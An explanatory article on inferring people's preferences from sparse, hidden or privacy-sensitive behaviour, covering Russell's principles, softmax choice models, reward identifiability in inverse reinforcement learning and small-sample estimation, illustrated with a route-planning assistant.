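# Learning people's preferences from behaviour that is sparse, hidden or ethically costly to observe

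## What it means to learn preferences from behaviour

Preference learning means inferring what people want from evidence about them, most often their behaviour. Economists have long inferred tastes from purchases and travel choices. AI researchers took up the same problem because many of their systems have to act for someone who has never written down what counts as acting well.

A route-planning assistant on a phone is a small example of learning preferences from behaviour. It can send a driver to work by a main road, which takes 20 minutes, or by back streets, which take 25. Some drivers would give up five minutes for a quieter trip and others would not, and this driver has never told the assistant which they prefer. The assistant must estimate how much the driver values quiet from a map, a clock and a record of some earlier trips.

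### Russell's three principles

The best-known argument for building AI systems this way comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and let it optimise. Russell thinks this breaks down outside games and laboratories, because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue the faulty version anyway. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, offers three principles in its place:

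1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

Russell meant these principles as guidance for researchers, not as laws for machines to follow. The second principle contributes most to safety, since a machine that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to ask, to accept correction and to let the person switch it off. The third principle ties the word "preference" to something a machine can observe. If a supposed preference made no difference to any "actual or hypothetical choice", Russell argues, it would probably be meaningless to say it existed. The third principle also lets the machine become more useful over time, because information about preferences keeps flowing from people to the machine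 while it runs. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell treats this as the main difference from ordinary AI design.

"Behaviour" here covers far more than in everyday speech. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) includes inaction, commands, requests, permissions and the things people have made, as well as ordinary choices. Stating a preference also counts. In *Human Compatible*, an alien visitor inspects empty houses and infers from vases placed in the middle of tables that their owners do not want them to fall.

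Because Russell counts speech as behaviour, a driver who tells the assistant "I hate the ring road" has supplied evidence under the third principle, just as a driver who keeps avoiding the ring road has. Designers who cannot watch someone, or ought not to, therefore still have other behaviour to work with. A narrower reading would push them towards watching people and away from talking to them. However, the principle, read broadly, excludes very little. Under it, designers may not write in a set of values by hand, but they have no guidance on which evidence to trust when a driver praises the back streets and takes the main road. Speech is also no easier to interpret than action. Russell would have machines treat what people tell them as moves in a game, since people sometimes have reasons to mislead and can be honestly wrong about themselves.

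### The basic terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of outcomes or options, which may or may not show in what the person does. Russell's definition is very broad. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, your preference would be the life you would pick, unless you were indifferent. A route planner needs to learn only a small part of such preferences.

A *reward function* represents preferences as numbers, by describing how good each state or action is for the person. For the driver, a simple one might be

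reward = −(total minutes) − w × (minutes in heavy traffic)

where w is the number of extra minutes the driver would accept to avoid one minute of traffic. Suppose the 20-minute main road includes 16 minutes of traffic and the 25-minute back streets include 4. If w is 0.5, the main road scores −28 and the back streets −27, so the back streets win by a point. If w is 0.25, the main road wins by two. Learning this driver's preference comes down to learning w.

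A *policy* is the rule that determines which action a person or system takes in each situation, such as a driver's rule of taking back streets unless they are late. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed sequences of actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Copying the driver's policy directly would be simpler, but a reward function can guide action in situations that the recorded behaviour never covered. For example, a driver who moves to a new city can no longer use the old routes but still dislikes traffic. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the methods that economists and computer scientists have developed for this problem, gives this as a main reason for wanting a reward function.

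Two further pairs of terms describe the evidence. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's choices, and a *stated preference* is one the person reports when asked. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that a system records as a by-product of use, such as the driver ignoring a suggested turn or lingering over one of the routes on the screen. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement the driver gives on purpose, such as a star rating at the end of a trip. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make much the same distinction between information that people have "purposefully communicated" and information they have "leaked".

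### The standard choice model

An observer who wants to infer preferences from actions needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how preferences lead to actions and how often people err. The crudest choice model assumes that people always do what is best for them. Russell illustrates the problem with a chess player who blunders and loses. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would infer that the player wanted to lose.

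The usual choice model allows for mistakes. The probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × utility), where utility is the option's value to the person, here the reward calculated above. Written out in full:

P(option) = exp(β × utility of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the driver chooses at random. As β grows, the driver comes closer to taking the best route every time. With two options, the probability of choosing each one depends only on β and the gap in utility. A driver for whom the back streets are one point better takes them 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% if β is 3. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this model the default for stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Economists call it the multinomial logit,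 and many machine learning researchers call it softmax.

To learn from a choice, the assistant uses the formula to calculate how probable the observed trip would have been under each candidate value of w, then shifts its belief towards the values that made the trip likely. Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula can treat corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off as choices, provided the designer specifies what else the person could have done and what each alternative would have meant for the robot's actions. If the driver cancels navigation halfway, the alternative was to let it carry on, so the assistant learns something about the rest of the planned route. Jeon and colleagues also warn that nobody observes the list of alternatives, and the designer may get it wrong. For example, if a driver has never heard of the back streets, taking the main road reveals nothing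 about whether they would prefer them.

The randomness in the model has two interpretations. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average, and β is lower when the person accepts a larger shortfall from the best option. In the economic tradition that Rawat and Rust describe, the person makes no mistake. The driver has reasons the observer cannot see, perhaps an empty tank and a petrol station on the main road, and 1/β measures how much those unseen reasons vary. Under suitable assumptions both accounts produce identical probabilities, so the assistant cannot tell from the choices alone which is right. It ought to respond differently in each case, though, because a driver who took the main road by mistake might welcome a prompt and one who needed petrol would not.

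β is also harder to interpret than its description suggests. Double all the utilities and halve β, and every probability stays as it was. Pitis concludes that choice data identify only the product of the two, so nobody can call a driver reliable or erratic without first fixing the units of utility. This is a mild instance of a wider result, that even unlimited behaviour can leave preferences underdetermined.

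Near-duplicate options, which are common in road networks, cause a more practical error. Suppose a driver is indifferent between the main road and the back streets and uses each half the time. If the map lists nine versions of the back-street route, differing by a turn or two, the model treats them as nine separate options. To fit the main road's 50% share, it must then assign the main road a much higher utility than each back-street route, with exp(β × the gap in utility) equal to nine. The assistant would wrongly infer that the driver strongly prefers main roads. Economists call this the red bus / blue bus problem. Pitis describes the standard fix, the nested logit, which groups similar options and models the choice between groups separately from the choice within them.

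Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem because the formula cannot represent a person who reliably picks the worse option. So long as β is positive, the better option always gets the higher probability, and lowering β only brings the odds closer to even. If the driver was once stuck for an hour in the back streets and has overestimated the delay there ever since, the assistant will treat the mistake as a preference. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of holding β fixed, because human errors often follow a pattern. They used two sets of questions designed to trigger cognitive biases to build pairs of answers, one sound and one biased, and simulated judgements that by default preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They used a language model to estimate how likely each judgement was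 to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the suspect ones. This gives biased judgements less weight, but only if the bias is recognised.

### Sparse, hidden and costly behaviour

Russell told Quanta Magazine that learning preferences from behaviour faces two major challenges: people behave far from rationally, and their preferences change. Even if a driver never made mistakes and had fixed preferences, three other difficulties would remain.

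Behaviour may be *sparse*. Say the assistant has three recorded trips, all by the back streets, and takes β to be 1. A driver who finds the back streets one point better would produce that record 39% of the time, an indifferent driver 12.5% of the time, and a driver who finds the main road one point better about 2% of the time. Three trips make the last driver unlikely, but they are weak evidence for choosing between the other two.

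It may be *hidden*. The driver might have a firm view about which route to take in an emergency, such as when a child in the back is sick, but never have had to act on it. This is a real preference by Russell's test, because it would determine what the driver chose in a hypothetical case, but no trip record contains it. Ordinary commutes are poor evidence of it, since a person who likes quiet roads on the way to work may care only about speed on the way to a hospital.

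Behaviour may also be *ethically costly to observe*, meaning that collecting data about it harms or wrongs the person. A driver's location history detailed enough to show a taste for quiet roads will also show any regular visits to a clinic. The driver may have told nobody about those visits, and the assistant does not need to know about them to plan a commute.

More monitoring would ease the first two difficulties but worsen the third. If the phone logged every journey for a year, the assistant would have hundreds of trips instead of three, and it might catch the one night when the driver did race to a hospital. It would also have every visit to the clinic. This trade-off is especially poor for hidden behaviour. Emergencies are rare, so the assistant must record a great deal of ordinary life to catch one, and it will catch none if none happens. The most informative trips are also often the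 ones a person would least want recorded. Whether the driver should have to accept such monitoring is an ethical question that better statistics cannot settle. In *Human Compatible*, Russell counts the abundance of behavioural data among the reasons for optimism, and mentions in parentheses that it is "subject to privacy constraints". Those constraints are a large part of the problem for anyone working with one person's sparse and sensitive record.

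### What plentiful data look like

By contrast, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned a reward function for roads from 110 million trips taken within two weeks. Their model gives each stretch of road a reward based on features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and road type, and a search algorithm then finds the route with the highest total reward. The largest version had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate adjustments for individual stretches of road. Rawat and Rust describe the work as the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning.

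Barnes and colleagues report a 16–24% improvement in route quality, measured as the share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. For driving worldwide, recommending the fastest route matched 39% of trips. Adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised that to 43%, and the learned rewards raised it to 50%, a relative gain of 16% over the hand-set version. The 24% is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, where the share rose from 45% to 56% in nine test cities, as the team had no worldwide data for them. Exact matching is a strict test because the average drive in the data crosses about a hundred road segments and one different turn counts as a failure. The overlap between the recommended and actual routes, a more lenient measure, rose from 69% to 72% for driving worldwide.

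Even on this scale, the learned rewards reflect more than preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model fitted their trips by giving that stretch a large positive reward. This reward corrects for the map error and is not evidence of whether anyone likes the road. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some may have been following Google's earlier suggestions.

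The study has a more basic limitation for the driver choosing between the main road and the back streets. It overcame sparsity by pooling many people's trips, so the model learns preferences for each region but not for each person. Someone who loves quiet roads in a city of hurried drivers gets the hurried drivers' route. Barnes and colleagues suggest personalisation as a next step. Privacy requirements prevented them from publishing their dataset, even though the trips had been stripped of users' identities. A personal model would need some way to link each driver's trips, and linking them would reveal the visits to the clinic.

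## What behaviour can and cannot reveal

Linking one driver's trips reduces that driver's privacy, so a designer should first check whether the trips could answer the question at all, by imagining unlimited data of the same kind. If only one answer would fit those data, the preference is *identifiable* from them, and the remaining difficulty is the error from small samples. If two answers would fit equally well, recording more trips of the same kind would further reduce the driver's privacy without helping the designer choose between them.

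### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

The basic form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes a known environment (the available actions and where each one leads) and a person who acts optimally in it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem formally in 2000 and acknowledged that it has no unique answer. Each turn the driver takes gives the assistant an inequality stating that the turn was worth at least as much to the driver as the alternatives. Many reward functions satisfy all of these inequalities.

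Some of this ambiguity is superficial. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are the same numbers shifted and rescaled. A reward function that gives every state the same reward also fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. Amin and Singh call these cases *representational* unidentifiability, and no experiment removes them. They use *experimental* unidentifiability for behaviour that would be optimal under two reward functions that describe different incentives.

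Behaviour cannot reveal rewards for situations that never arise. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that the reward for an impossible move can be changed to any value without affecting behaviour. If no ferry crosses the river, we cannot tell from a driver's trips how much they would like one, though this does no harm until a ferry service opens.

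Behaviour also provides too little information about the situations that do arise. If a town has 1,000 junctions with three exits each, and every exit has its own reward, there are 3,000 unknown numbers. Under the softmax model, unlimited trips reveal the probability of each exit, but the three probabilities at a junction must add up to one, so the trips supply only 2,000 independent numbers. Rawat and Rust describe the usual remedy in economics, which is to assume that the reward for one "anchor" action in each state is already known. This supplies the missing 1,000 numbers. If the assumed values are wrong, the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly, but its rewards, and perhaps its predictions, will be wrong.

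### A three-state example

The missing numbers, one for each junction, correspond to a transformation called *potential shaping*:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state a person leaves and s′ is the state they enter. The discount factor γ is the weight the person gives to a reward one step later, and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, with zero for the final one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change never alters which policies are optimal.

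Suppose the only states are home, the back streets and work, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be −10 for the back streets and zero for home and work.

| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to work by the main road | −10 | −10 |
| Home to the back streets | −4 | −4 + 0.9 × (−10) = −13 |
| Back streets to work | −5 | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Whole trip by the back streets | −4 + 0.9 × (−5) = −8.5 | −13 + 0.9 × 5 = −8.5 |

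The back streets score 1.5 points more than the other route under both reward functions, because the penalty for entering them in R′ cancels the bonus for leaving them. A softmax driver with β = 1 therefore takes the back streets 82% of the time under both functions. If Φ(home) were 2, both routes would lose two points under R′ and the gap would stay the same. The two functions nevertheless describe different people. Under R, the driver mildly dislikes both legs of the trip, while under R′ the driver hates turning into the back streets and enjoys driving from there to work.

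The difference matters once the roads change. Suppose the council builds a link so that the same left turn from home now leads straight to work. If the assistant has stored a reward for each turn, then under R the left turn is worth −4 and the main road −10, so it recommends the left turn. Under R′ the left turn is worth −13, so it recommends the main road. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards that explain behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Storing a reward for each stretch of road would avoid this mistake, but nobody has driven the new link, so the trips provide no evidence about its reward.

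### What remains ambiguous under each choice model

The remaining ambiguity depends on how the assistant assumes people choose. If the driver always takes the best route, the trips show only which route is best. The record would look the same whether the back streets were better by 1.5 points or by 90.

A driver who sometimes errs reveals more about their preferences, because the frequency of the errors shows how close the options are in value. Skalse and colleagues study two versions of the softmax model. In the *Boltzmann-rational* version, the driver weighs each turn as if they would choose perfectly from then on. In the *maximum causal entropy* version, they weigh it as if they would keep choosing noisily, which makes a turn more attractive if it leads to many acceptable options. Even if β is known, behaviour under either version cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential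 shaping or by a redistribution of reward among outcomes the driver does not control. For example, if a turn sometimes meets a green light and sometimes a red one, the trips can determine the average reward for the turn but not how much the driver minds the red light.

Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from an ambiguous quantity inherits its ambiguity, so processing the data more cleverly does not help. They also show that the ambiguity is acceptable when every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. For example, an assistant that will only ever plan trips on today's roads can ignore the difference between R and R′.

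### When the choice model is wrong

These results assume a correct model of human choice, and no such model exists. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore work out how far real behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

The perfect-choice model can barely accommodate mistakes. If a careless driver sometimes takes the worse road, the model must treat the two roads as equally good. The Boltzmann-rational model handles mistakes much better. If the best action in every situation is also the most common one, an assistant that fits this model to unlimited data will identify the best action correctly. This holds even if people's errors follow a different pattern from the one the model assumes, though the assistant may misjudge how much better the best action is. It does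 not hold when people make systematic mistakes, because the worse action is then the more common one.

The maximum causal entropy model can fail even when the condition holds. Suppose a driver takes the back streets on 60% of trips and the main road on 40%, and the back streets then split into three equally good routes, which the driver uses equally often. With β set to 1 and no discounting, the Boltzmann-rational model implies that the back streets are better than the main road by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. The maximum causal entropy model adds ln 3, or 1.10 points, to the value of the back streets because they offer three routes. To fit the same 60%, each back-street route must then be 0.69 points *worse* than the main road. The two models imply opposite preferences from the same trips, and no number of further trips would show which is right.

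More realistic models of choice reduce such errors but do not eliminate them. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but psychologists find that impatience is strongest over short delays and that people often care about risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong choice model caused large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate one reduced them. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. An observer could instead learn the choice model from data, but this raises the question of what the observer could learn without assuming anything about how people choose.

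### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, the process that turns rewards into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. They assume the observer knows the full policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any amount of monitoring could reveal. The observer must still infer both the reward function and the planner from that one policy.

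Suppose a driver always takes the back streets. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- The driver is rational, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever the driver does and 0 for anything else.
- The driver is perfectly irrational and always picks the worst option. The reward function is the first one with its sign reversed.
- The driver has fixed habits that no reward would change, and the reward is zero everywhere.

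A helpful assistant should choose the back streets on the first account and the main road on the second. On the third, the choice makes no difference. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, draws a contrast with physics, where two theories with identical predictions are equally usable in practice. Preferences are different because the assistant will act on the reward function as well as use it to predict what the driver does next.

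The problem extends beyond these three cases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so without assumptions about the planner the observer cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever the assistant then does, under some possible reward function it will fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

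Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that it favours the wrong explanations here:

1. Every explanation that fits must contain the policy, since feeding the reward function to the planner produces it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself.
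2. The three explanations above consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as short as any explanation can be.
3. A sensible explanation needs more. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those buyers must separate such effects from their taste for chocolate.

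The first two steps hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the third as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what is rational and change their minds when someone argues with them. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity alone cannot identify what a person wants. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward in the most sensible explanation produces another that predicts the same behaviour, is almost exactly as short, and implies that the person wants the opposite.

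*Normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like would settle the matter, but observation alone cannot supply them. The standard choice model already contains one. It assumes that β is positive, which rules out a driver who reliably picks the worst route. People must share many more such assumptions, or they could not agree as often as they do about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table, holding a strong hand and calling Bob's bet. She may want the money and think that Bob's hand is probably weaker. She may instead want to flatter him by letting him win, and read his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Friends could find out by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but they would rely on their own assumptions about how people pursue money and love.

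Every working system that infers preferences relies on assumptions, so the argument is not a reason to reject any particular system. But it does mean that part of every inferred preference comes from the designer, and collecting more data will never test that part. The designer can at least state the assumptions so that the driver can dispute them. However, if the designer describes a person's irrationalities in full, a system could exploit them.

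### The inversion problem

Even an observer with a sensible view of human rationality has to separate what people want from the circumstances they act in. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, calls this the *inversion problem*. Behaviour B depends on both a mental state M and a context C, so that

P(B | M, C) ≠ P(B | M)

and an observer who works backwards from B to M while ignoring C will go wrong. The slides use the example of two conference reviewers. One writes 800-word reviews and the other 400-word reviews, and the first looks more thorough. In fact the first is a senior professor with a light teaching load, and the second is a postdoc who works 60-hour weeks and writes reviews at midnight. A system that learns mainly from long reviews will end up serving the professor better, which brings it still more of the professor's reviews.

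A driver who never takes the quiet road may dislike it, may not know it exists, or may never have the extra five minutes. If the assistant starts by thinking these explanations equally likely, and each would keep the driver off the road entirely, it will still give each a probability of one third however many trips it observes. But the explanations call for different responses. The assistant should leave a driver who dislikes the road alone, show the road to one who doesn't know about it, and suggest it at the weekend to one who is short of time.

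This problem is easier than Armstrong and Mindermann's because context can often be observed in principle. The assistant could tell the explanations apart if it knew what the driver had seen on the map and when they were due at work, but it would have to record searches and calendars as well as trips. The slides recommend collecting explicit judgements alongside behaviour, and asking the driver one question about the quiet road might replace months of such records.

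### Observing people in several environments

The most direct way to reduce reward ambiguity is to watch the same person under different conditions. In the three-state example, if the driver turns left once the new link road opens, that rules out R′. Other shaped versions of the reward remain possible, because any Φ above about −6.7 for the back streets also predicts a left turn, but a further change to the roads could narrow the range again.

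Amin and Singh show that if the observer can choose where every action leads, a small, logarithmic number of experiments recovers an optimal agent's reward function up to its scale and an additive constant. If the observer must pick from a fixed list of environments, choosing the most informative one at each step is nearly optimal. Both approaches require changing the agent's environment repeatedly, which is feasible for a mouse in a maze but not for a town's commuters.

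*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two existing environments differ enough for behaviour in them to reveal the rewards behind it. The test builds on work by Cao and colleagues, and a designer who knows where actions lead in each environment can run it before collecting any behaviour. It stacks the descriptions of the two environments into one matrix. With n states, the rewards can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its rows are linearly independent. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, two environments that differed only in how often moves went astray passed the test.

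In many real settings, some part of the situation changes by itself, unaffected by anything the person does. Rolland and colleagues prove that behaviour from any number of such environments cannot identify the full reward function. For example, a driver's choice of route doesn't alter the rain, so it cannot show whether they enjoy rain as such. The assistant can still plan well without knowing this. In a simulated grid with changing winds, behaviour from four wind patterns was enough to predict the best policy under a new one, although the reward function stayed ambiguous.

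Another way to identify the reward function is to restrict the possibilities. In a simulation of a firm's investment decisions, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward function exactly, but only after assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities. The earlier formula for the driver, with its single unknown w, makes the same kind of assumption. Such assumptions require no extra monitoring, but they exclude preferences that the formula doesn't include, such as a driver's liking for trees.

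Different environments can also help with the inversion problem. Suppose the assistant shows the driver the quiet road on a free Saturday and the driver still goes the other way. Ignorance and lack of time are no longer good explanations, so the assistant learns more from this one trip than from a year of commutes. Choosing the situation deliberately can therefore reduce the number of trips the assistant has to record, but it is more intrusive in another way, because the assistant has to know that the driver is free and arrange the test. Waiting for roadworks to change the available routes avoids interfering with the driver, but the assistant has to keep recording trips in the meantime.

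None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They assumed that the observer knew the person's behaviour in every situation from the start, and the sign-reversed explanation still fitted all of it. The results for several environments depend on people choosing optimally or according to a known model.

### Observing several people

Rolland and colleagues' results also apply to different people, which looks attractive when there is little data on any one person. Two drivers on the same roads can be enough if one is more patient than the other, since a difference in discount factors can substitute for a difference in environments. Whether the people differ in discount factor or environment, the proof requires them to share a reward function.

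That requirement is reasonable for trained experts doing the same job but much less so for commuters, because the assistant is meant to learn how one driver's tastes differ from other people's. If one driver loves quiet roads and another hates them, treating the two drivers as one person yields a reward function that describes neither. Observing several people may mean recording less about each of them, but it extends monitoring to people who have no interest in the question. The assistant also still needs some of the driver's own behaviour to check that the others resemble that driver.

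### Settling for what every consistent reward function implies

A designer can also accept the ambiguity and rely only on conclusions that hold under every reward function consistent with the data. This requires no further monitoring. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about changed conditions are fully determined even when the rewards are not.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) extends the idea to cases where the reward functions consistent with the data give different answers. Its method chooses the answer whose worst possible error is smallest and reports the size of that error, whereas most existing methods pick one reward function more or less arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. When the answer is a single number, the method chooses the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that the data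 allow.

A simulation illustrates the method with a three-lane road on which a person, also named Alice, values some roadside objects more than others. The method estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, for which the true figure is 0.39. Six pieces of simulated feedback leave a range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Arbitrarily picking a reward function consistent with the feedback would have a worst-case error of 1.64.

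However, the range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback are not enough to tell which way Alice prefers to steer. The method also depends on how the designer defines "consistent". Lazzati and Metelli assume a limit on how far Alice's demonstrated behaviour falls short of her best option. Without such an assumption, the opposite of every consistent reward function would also be consistent, so the range would be symmetrical around zero and its midpoint would be zero whatever Alice did.

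## Estimating preferences from a few observations

Even if unlimited trips would show how much a driver prefers the quiet road, the assistant has only the trips it has recorded. A short record can leave the strength of that preference very uncertain.

### What ten trips can show

Say the driver took the quiet road on 7 of 10 trips. A convenient summary is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of quiet trips divided by other trips. Under the softmax model with two routes, it estimates β times the utility gap, the product that choice data identify. The estimate here is ln(7/3), or 0.85, with a standard error of √(1/7 + 1/3), or 0.69. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

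| Quiet trips | Log-odds | Approximate 95% interval | The same interval as a share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | −0.5 to 2.2 | 38% to 90% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.27 | 60% to 78% |

The first interval includes zero, so ten trips do not rule out an indifferent driver, or even one who mildly prefers the main road, but a hundred trips in the same proportion rule out both. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of trips, so halving it takes four times as many trips, and each extra month of recording narrows it less than the month before.

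The approximation fails for the shortest records. If the driver took the quiet road on all three recorded trips, the formula divides by zero. An exact binomial method gives a range of 29% to 100% for the driver's long-run share of quiet trips.

These calculations also treat the trips as independent, but ten commutes in a fortnight may reflect one decision repeated out of habit. If the correlation between any two trips is 0.3, ten trips provide about as much information as 2.7 independent ones.

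### The assumed reliability of choices

The assistant can reach a firmer conclusion by assuming more. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, "prefers quiet" and "prefers fast", and initially thinks them equally likely. For this calculation, let β be reliability times the utility gap, and assume β is the same under both hypotheses. Each quiet choice then multiplies the odds of "prefers quiet" by e^β.

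If β is 1, three quiet choices raise the odds to about 20 to 1, or 95% confidence. If β is 0.2, the same three choices give 65%, and reaching 95% would take 15 quiet choices in a row. An assistant that thinks the two values of β are equally likely is 83% confident after three quiet choices.

The 95% also depends on which hypotheses the assistant leaves out. With β at 1, adding an indifferent driver as a third equally likely possibility lowers it to 73%. The two-hypothesis calculation also counts only the surplus of quiet trips over fast ones, so it gives the same 98% confidence for a driver who takes the quiet road on 52 of 100 trips as for one who takes it on four out of four. But with β at 1, drivers should take their preferred road 73% of the time, so a share of 52% fits neither hypothesis. The log-odds interval for that record runs from −0.31 to 0.47. Before reporting any confidence,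 a designer should check that the choice model could plausibly have produced the record.

Designers often set β to 1 by default. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this default in simulated grid worlds, where a robot had to infer a reward function from five pieces of feedback. When the simulated person made many mistakes, the default led to much worse inferences than a β fitted to that person. Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low, because a high β makes the robot treat every slip as strong evidence of preference, whereas a low β mostly leaves it less certain. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low without a good estimate. A low guess burdens the person observed, however, because the assistant needs to see more trips to reach any given confidence.

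A designer can also estimate β by giving people a known goal and counting their errors. In the simulations, 20 pieces of this calibration feedback worked nearly as well as knowing the true β. The fitted β helped even when the simulated person was short-sighted, a bias the softmax model does not describe, but not when the person was over-optimistic. A study with seven real users gave similar results. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery, but made little difference to inference from simple comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. One value of β will therefore rarely suit every kind of behaviour. Calibration also relies on people pursuing an assigned goal as carefully as their own.

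The set of options a person is assumed to have matters as much as β. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) simulated people steering towards a goal past lava they could see only when close to it. A robot that assumes such people could have produced any path will mistake their detours for preferences. The paper's method assumes a smaller set of options, and it recovered the simulated people's preferences from their imperfect paths.

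### Pooling across people

When one person has few recorded choices, data from other people can help estimate their preferences. Suppose other drivers in the city take the quiet road on about 80% of trips. The assistant can express this as a Beta(8,2) prior, which has the same effect as ten earlier trips by this driver, eight of them on the quiet road. If the driver then takes the quiet road on one of three trips, the estimate is (8 + 1) ÷ (10 + 3), or 69%, compared with 33% from those three trips alone.

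For most drivers 69% will be the better guess, since one trip in three could easily be chance. For an unusual driver the estimate is poor and improves slowly. If a driver's true rate is 20%, the expected estimate after n trips is (8 + 0.2n) ÷ (10 + n), which falls below one half only after more than ten trips and takes 110 trips to come within five percentage points of the true rate.

The right weight for the prior depends on how much people differ. A Beta(0.8, 0.2) prior has the same 80% average as Beta(8, 2) but describes a city where most drivers feel strongly one way or the other. Under it, the same three trips give an estimate of 45%. Beta(8, 2) implies that only about two drivers in 100,000 take the quiet road on 20% of trips or fewer. If such drivers are more common than that, the prior has the wrong shape, and the resulting errors harm those drivers.

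One way to correct the prior's shape is to divide people into groups. Suppose nine in ten drivers take the quiet road on 80% of trips and the rest take it on 20%. If a new driver takes it on one of their first four trips, the probability that they belong to the smaller group is 64%, and the estimate of how often they take the quiet road falls to 42%. With a Beta(8,2) prior, that estimate would still be 64%. *P-GenRM* (2026) does something similar for language models. It clusters users by their inferred preferences, then adjusts each cluster's prototype until it predicts its members' choices. The prototypes serve as priors for new users who have given little feedback, but someone who resembles no cluster still gets a poor prior.

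The simplest form of pooling fits one reward function to everybody. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) notes that, for language models, this satisfies neither of two users with opposite tastes. But the approach is hard to beat when data are scarce. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared personalised reward models on PRISM, a dataset of 1,287 users who chose between language model responses in about six dialogues each. A single shared model predicted 64.4% of choices. None of the six earlier personalised methods did better overall, and some did worse.

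### Assuming that few things matter

Another approach is to restrict the driver's possible preferences by assuming that only a few road features matter. A map may describe each road by 100 features, while the driver cares about three of them. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) calculated how much this assumption reduces the error. With d features and n comparisons, the best achievable error is of order d/n. If only k features matter, it falls to order k × log(d/k)/n, even though nobody knows in advance which k they are. For 3 features out of 100, the numerator falls from 100 to about 10.5, so ignoring constant factors, the assistant needs roughly a tenth as many trips for the same error.

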